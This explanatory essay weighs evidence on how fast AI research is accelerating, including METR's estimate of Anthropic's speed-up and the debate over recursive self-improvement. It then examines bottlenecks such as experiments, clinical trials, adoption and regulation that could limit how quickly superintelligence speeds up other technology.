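*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with a harvest but can gather only the low-hanging fruit. METR tried to measure how much progress AI can make using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that contestants had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and that a 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work, worth some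 $2,500. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and a budget of up to $10,000. People could have made about four 1% gains for $10,000, though the estimate of human costs is very uncertain. AI agents had made only small contributions by then.

### Evidence from inside the companies

AI companies use AI much more in their own research than they did a year ago. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. An OpenAI chart described by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. These figures measure research inputs, so they can't show how much research output has increased.

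Anthropic has published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share, as rated by Anthropic's own models, rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. If Claude took over work that had occupied 26% of the researchers' time, and they spent that time on the rest, the company would get through its research about 1.35 times as fast. The code that Anthropic's engineers merged each day increased much more, about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. But AI systems can write long programs that do little, as the original Riemann code showed.

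The pace of progress is better evidence. Anthropic at first found no sustained doubling of its pace, and its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. In late 2026, METR published a longer investigation inside the company. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's staff had not expected such a large change.

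The investigators were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration in late 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* notes that METR used Anthropic's internal measure of capability and unpublished data, so outsiders have to take much of the report on trust. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop a further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

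Mowshowitz accepts that public models' scores fit a steady trend with a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when METR adds Anthropic's unreleased models. Naam looked mainly at published data and saw no acceleration, so the difference in data may explain part of the disagreement.

Naam has since pointed out that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than prominent forecasts had predicted. This is a reason to distrust those forecasts, but it doesn't contradict METR's finding, because agents that can't finish long tasks alone may still double the speed of a research team that uses them for short ones.

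The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress now costs more in research spending than the last. Progress could still accelerate if spending grows fast enough. Chip research became less productive for more than 40 years, but chips improved at a steady rate because companies kept spending more. AI companies have raised their spending much faster than chip companies did. Dwarkesh Patel expects AI research to follow the pattern of mathematics, where AI systems improved suddenly by persistently trying known methods. However, testing an idea in AI research may require an expensive training run.

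Whether any of this counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. Woodhouse, in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, argues that a doubled pace largely meets Anthropic's definition. A single doubling doesn't meet other definitions, which require AI to work without people or growth to keep accelerating by itself. Mowshowitz warns that a simple extrapolation of METR's results puts full self-improvement less than a year away, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance that AI systems that fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027 at somewhat less than even.

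### From better AI to other technology

Faster progress in AI may not carry over to other technology. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. AI needs only the narrow ones to speed up its own improvement. Software, games and mathematics might then advance very quickly while fields with slower and messier feedback lag behind. An AI system that improved itself this way might also discover how to learn from much less data, which would help it in those slower fields.

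The forecasts of compressed progress therefore combine claims that rest on very different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Ideas have been getting harder to find | decades of data on chips, crops and the US economy |
| Computing and algorithms for AI improve several-fold a year | about a decade of data, less certain for algorithms |
| Anthropic's AI now improves about twice as fast as before | METR's estimate, from partly secret data |
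| AI caused most of that acceleration | METR's guess |
| AI's capacity for research will keep growing this fast | extrapolation |
| Thousands of times more research effort would still bring large gains | assumption about λ |
| AI thinking can stand in for other kinds of research effort | assumption |
| ASI would find ideas that people never would | assumption |

The measured increase is twofold and comes from AI research at one company. Amodei, MacAskill and Moorhouse predict a roughly tenfold increase in fields where researchers also have to grow cells, build prototypes or wait for patients to recover.

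## What would hold the pace back

Human cells in a laboratory dish divide about once a day, no matter how intelligent the biologist is. New technology faces many such delays as scientists run experiments, engineers build equipment, doctors test drugs on patients, regulators review the results, and people start using the product. Whether ASI could bring a century of progress in a decade depends on how many of these delays it could shorten.

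### How one slow step limits the whole

Amdahl's law, which limits what a team of AI agents gains from extra members, also shows what happens when AI speeds up only part of a job. If the part it can't speed up took a share *s* of the original time, and the rest becomes *k* times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Suppose a new ship coating takes ten years to develop, and for two of those years test panels have to hang in seawater. The share *s* is then one-fifth. An ASI that did the other eight years of work 1,000 times as fast would finish that work in about three days, but the project would still take just over two years. The project would go 4.98 times as fast, and even infinitely fast thinking could not raise that above 5 times.

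An AGI that did the same work only ten times as fast would finish the project in 2.8 years, a speed-up of 3.6. Replacing it with an ASI 100 times faster would save less than another ten months. To finish the whole project ten times as fast, as the fast forecasts require, the steps that AI can't speed up would have to take up less than a tenth of the original time.

The law assumes that the job stays the same size. The computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with more computing power tend to take on larger problems. An ASI could design 1,000 coatings, and engineers could hang them all in the sea on the same day. They would still wait two years, but would then have 1,000 results to choose from. AI might therefore increase the number of inventions much more than it shortens the wait for each one, if there is room to test them all.

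### Weak links in the economy

Economists apply similar reasoning to everything people produce. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate. He calls such steps "weak links".

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out what happens if AI takes over a share *a* of the economy and does that work infinitely well:

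output after / output before = (1 / (1 − a))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here σ (sigma) measures how easily more of one task makes up for a shortage of another. At 0, extra work on one task doesn't help at all, and at 1 or above, enough of it can make up for any shortage. They put cognitive work that AI could do at a third of the US economy. If σ is 0.3, their preferred value, automating all that work perfectly raises output by less than a fifth. Output rises by half if σ is 0.5 and more than triples if it is 0.75.

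The answer depends heavily on a number that nobody can measure for work AI has not yet taken over. The calculation also assumes that everyone else's work stays the same. If the accountants and programmers whom AI replaced became builders and nurses, the remaining tasks would have more workers and the gain would be larger.

AI would take over more tasks over time, which matters more for productivity growth than getting better at a fixed set of tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have missed at least 87% of their later productivity growth. The estimate relies on ChatGPT's account of what businesses automated and when, which the two economists call a "heroic measurement".

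In their cautious scenario, AI continues past patterns, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would have been on the old trend. In the fastest scenario, machines in every industry improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and becomes infinite around 2060, once the last weak links are gone. Genewein and colleagues expect this kind of growth to level off well before infinity, as it does in natural systems, but don't know when. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), considers even the fastest scenario too slow. Growth in that scenario reaches 13% a year by 2040, while Bayesian Investor predicts at least 30% because he expects automation to come sooner. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously they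 take weak links.

In this model, a weak link is a task that still needs people. An ASI with good enough robots might remove these weak links by doing every such task. But some physical processes, such as the corrosion of steel in seawater, would still take as long as they do now.

### Experiments and equipment

Testing whether a drug makes mice live longer takes about three years, because that is roughly how long mice live. Better planning can't shorten such a test, but it can reduce the number of tests needed. The drug company Novo Nordisk says it used to design, make and test a new molecule in around eight cycles of eight weeks each, but now needs only three cycles of four weeks with AI, according to CNA's *Big Pharma, with eye on Anthropic, says AI is shrinking drug discovery*. That cuts the total from about 64 weeks to 12, mostly because choosing better experiments reduces the number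 of cycles. The company has not shown how typical these figures are.

Robot laboratories could shorten the cycles further by working through the night. Ross King's robot Adam was already choosing and running its own yeast experiments in the 2000s. Bristol Myers Squibb, another drug company, told CNA that it plans next to connect its AI models to automated laboratories. Robots remove the time when nobody is at the bench, but they don't make the yeast grow faster.

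A computer model can sometimes replace an experiment, as AlphaFold did for many protein shapes. But AlphaFold learned from an archive of measured protein structures. A field without such an archive has to build one first, at the speed of the old experimental methods, unless a computer can calculate the answers from exact laws.

New equipment takes years to build even when its makers know exactly what they want. TSMC started building its first chip factory in Arizona in 2021 and began volume production there at the end of 2024, although it had been making similar chips in Taiwan for years. Some equipment also depends on skills that nobody has written down. Noah Smith writes in Noahpinion that the German company Zeiss polishes mirrors for chipmaking machines so smoothly that if one were as large as Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre high. The polishing relies on thousands of small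 tricks, and each employee knows only some of them.

Smith thinks AI could loosen this bottleneck without being cleverer than people. Workers would wear cameras and sensor gloves, and an AI system would combine the recordings, suggest small changes and learn from the results. He asks readers to imagine companies improving their production five times as fast. No company has shown a speedup like that yet, and a company using such a system would still have to run each trial batch through its machines.

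### One drug, from idea to patient

Medicine has the longest and best-documented waits. AI systems proposed both the molecule and the protein target for rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. Singh (2026), in *AI in drug discovery*, reports that its developers had a candidate ready for preclinical tests 18 months after choosing the protein. The usual methods would have taken three to four years. A trial with 71 patients then found signs that the drug improved their breathing, and it is moving toward Phase 3, the large trials that regulators require before approval, according to Technology Networks' *Where AI Fits in the Future of Drug Development*. AI saved about two years before preclinical testing, but the larger trials will have to last longer than the small one, which treated patients for only 12 weeks, because the disease takes years to run its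 course.

Drugs take 10 to 15 years to reach the market, and human trials take up 60% to 70% of that time, according to Swissinfo's *AI’s next pharma challenge* and an industry estimate in CNA. Swissinfo quotes Marty Makary, a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as saying that almost half the time between the first human trial and the application for approval is "dead time" spent on paperwork and data transfers. The table applies these figures to a drug that takes 15 years. The last column is a generous guess at how much time would remain with an ASI.

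| Stage | Years now | Years with an ASI | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and laboratory tests | 5 | 1 | making the compound and testing it in animals |
| Human trials | 9 | 5 | recruiting patients and following them |
| FDA review | 1 | 0.25 | checking the data and inspecting factories |
| Total | 15 | 6.25 | |

The drug would arrive 2.4 times as fast. Perfect discovery alone would remove the first five years, a speed-up of only 1.5 times. The next largest saving comes from cutting paperwork, which ordinary software and better organisation could do without superintelligence.

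Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. With one-year trials, the drug in the table would take 2.25 years, nearly seven times as fast as now. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* argues that he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Researchers testing an excellent drug still have to recruit volunteers, ship vials to hospitals and wait for side effects to develop.

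A superintelligence that designed better drugs could also reduce the delay caused by clinical trials. The number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs only about a quarter as many patients to show that it works. Fewer failed trials would also bring patients a working treatment sooner. If each trial takes five years and the first two drugs fail, the third arrives ten years later than if researchers had tested it first. But a small trial would miss rare harms, which regulators would still want to know about.

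About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, but there are some signs that AI is improving the odds. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports that companies built around AI get 45% of their drugs through Phase 2, compared with 29% for the industry. The evidence is limited. An earlier version of the comparison, in BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*, was based on ten completed trials and came from PitchBook, which supplies data to investors.

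Some companies now simulate trials with virtual patients, which takes a month or less. One of them, BioinvestGPT, gave Reuters its predictions for several drugs before the results were known and was right about five of the first six, according to Emirates 24/7's *Can AI predict drug trial failures before they happen?*. Random guessing with a coin would get at least five of six right 11% of the time. Six results are too few to establish that a simulation is good enough to replace a trial, though a company might reasonably use simulations to decide which drugs to try first.

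Trial phases can also overlap. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the FDA authorised it 11 months later. The company started each phase before the last had finished and built up production before it knew whether the vaccine worked. This is the best evidence that people can greatly shorten trials, and they did it without superintelligence. Designing the vaccine faster would have saved at most two days. The method depended on public money, 30,000 volunteers and a disease that spread quickly enough to infect many of them within months. A trial of a vaccine against a slow disease such as Alzheimer's could not produce a result so soon.

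Running many trials at once requires many patients. Swissinfo reports that 80% of trials already have significant delays because they can't enrol enough people. Jean-Philippe Vert, who heads the AI company Bioptimus, told Technology Networks (*AI Is Accelerating Drug Discovery, but Patients Will Prove Its True Value*) that drug companies say discovery used to take five to seven years and now takes less than two with AI. He warns that too many candidate drugs will now reach trials. If an ASI proposed 1,000 promising drugs and each needed 3,000 volunteers, the trials would need three million people, many of them with rare diseases.

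Doctors can shorten a trial by measuring an early sign of the outcome. In HIV trials, they measure the virus in the blood after a few months instead of waiting for patients to fall ill. But an early sign can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a warning sign of sudden death. In 1989, a trial found that patients on two of these drugs died at more than twice the rate of patients on a placebo. An ASI might identify better early signs than people have, but doctors would need at least one long trial for each sign to know they could rely on it.

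### From output to use

Software needs no clinical trial, and developers can send a new program to millions of people in a day, so faster work should reach users sooner in software than in any other field. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted AI tools with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete and two kinds of coding agent.

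| What they counted | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at each step toward the finished product. People still have to review the code, decide what to include and prepare the release. Demirer and colleagues estimate that σ, which measures how well one input can substitute for another, is 0.25 between the AI's output and this human work. That is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy.

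In four large app stores, the number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months has not. More of the new apps fail to find even a modest audience. They may be worse, or people may need longer to discover them, but the data don't show which. The study also leaves out most of the software that companies write for themselves. Some of the delay could disappear when AI reviews code well enough for people to let it approve its own changes, but users would have no more time to try new apps, even with an ASI.

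The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades. They distinguish four stages: inventing methods, developing products that use them, adopting those products, and changing organisations and laws so that society can benefit. Different things limit the speed of each stage, and better AI methods directly speed up only the first.

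Their main example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, American factories gained little productivity from electric motors. Owners gained much more once they rearranged whole factories around production lines, which also meant changing how they hired, trained and managed workers.

Learning by trial is also slow when mistakes can cause serious harm. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers couldn't let them crash millions of times. Tests can miss problems that appear only in use. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's tests, partly because it took account of whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, but it missed two-thirds of cases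 in hospitals.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that people are adopting AI more slowly than it seems. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of their working hours. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on a given day. These figures predate the coding agents of 2026, so they are weak evidence of adoption now.

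Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even self-improving AI would not escape these limits, because they lie outside the AI system. But some of the delay in their example came from a lack of ideas. Factory owners took decades to work out how to use electric motors well, and an ASI might have designed the production line in an afternoon. It could also help people start new companies, which have no old factory to rearrange. Narayanan and Kapoor reject superintelligence as usually conceived and do not try to describe a world that has it. They acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

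### Whether more intelligence keeps paying off

Soon after AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026, Smith asked in Noahpinion why daily life had changed so little. People still drove to the same jobs, and productivity was growing at a decent but unremarkable rate. The writer Ruxandra Teslo blames bottlenecks such as poor governance. Others suspect that intelligence itself has diminishing returns.

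François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly round, further polishing hardly matters. He thinks clever people are not quite at that limit and that machines also have more speed and memory, but argues that people can get most of those advantages from computers and notebooks. Clifford Sosin, whom Smith also quotes, argues that intelligence fills the gaps between known facts. This works very well in mathematics and coding, where the gaps are regular and answers are easy to check. But he says most of the world consists of complex systems, which we can learn more about only through new observations.

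Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect that AI will never do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections, because most of the remaining error comes from chance. They expect the same of persuading people to act against their own interests. AI has since beaten elite debaters at changing people's opinions on policy, but that is easier than getting people to act against their interests.

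Chollet has not measured how close people are to his limit. People turned out to be far from it in chess. They may well be closer to it in forecasting, but inventors don't have to predict everything. An engineer who can't predict how hard the wind will blow next March can still build a bridge that stands in any plausible storm. An ASI that was no better than people at forecasting elections could therefore still be a much better inventor.

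Smith takes diminishing returns seriously but still expects large gains, for reasons that don't require AI to be much smarter than a person. Companies can already build more AI whenever they like, whereas the number of human minds depends on birth rates. AI could also gather the unwritten skills of firms like Zeiss, though this is still a proposal. Finally, it may find what he calls "cloud laws", regularities too complicated for a person to grasp or explain but reliable enough to use. His example is human language, which linguists never reduced to simple rules but AI models learned to use anyway. No one knows whether plasmas or economies follow such laws.

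The lack of visible change in 2026 is consistent with both sides of the argument. If intelligence has diminishing returns, even very capable AI would leave the world much as it was. The world would also look much the same if AI were extremely useful but people had only just begun to reorganise around it, as in the early decades of electric power.

### Waits that people choose

People impose some delays deliberately. In 1960 and 1961, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, until its maker supplied better evidence of safety. The drug turned out to have caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, very few of them American. After a sudden stock-market crash in 2010, in which automated trading seems to have played a part, US regulators introduced new rules to halt trading when prices move too fast.

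Even if an ASI were right that its new drug needed no trial, people could only check by running one. Narayanan and Kapoor think societies probably will not, and should not, let AI developers rapidly expand experiments on people, whether to test drugs or economic policies. Such a limit would hold however intelligent the ASI was, as long as people remained in control.

Other delays protect nobody in particular but are hard to remove. US air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although everyone involved knows the problems this causes. Asimov Press gives the example of London, which has a housing shortage even though builders have known how to build houses for centuries. Planning rules and neighbours' objections limit construction. More intelligence might help people find a compromise that nobody has thought of, but those who benefit from the present rules could still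 refuse it.

Pressure to shorten medical approval is growing. In April 2026 the FDA announced a pilot programme to test whether AI can make early trials more efficient, and US health officials later announced further measures to speed trials up. China already runs early trials faster and more cheaply, which gives companies a reason to test their drugs there. The American changes are small so far. Waqas Haque, a cancer doctor at the University of Chicago, told CNA that he doesn't expect regulators to approve AI-enabled drugs any faster than others. His team counted 129 such drugs in trials in March 2026, up from about 117 eight months earlier.
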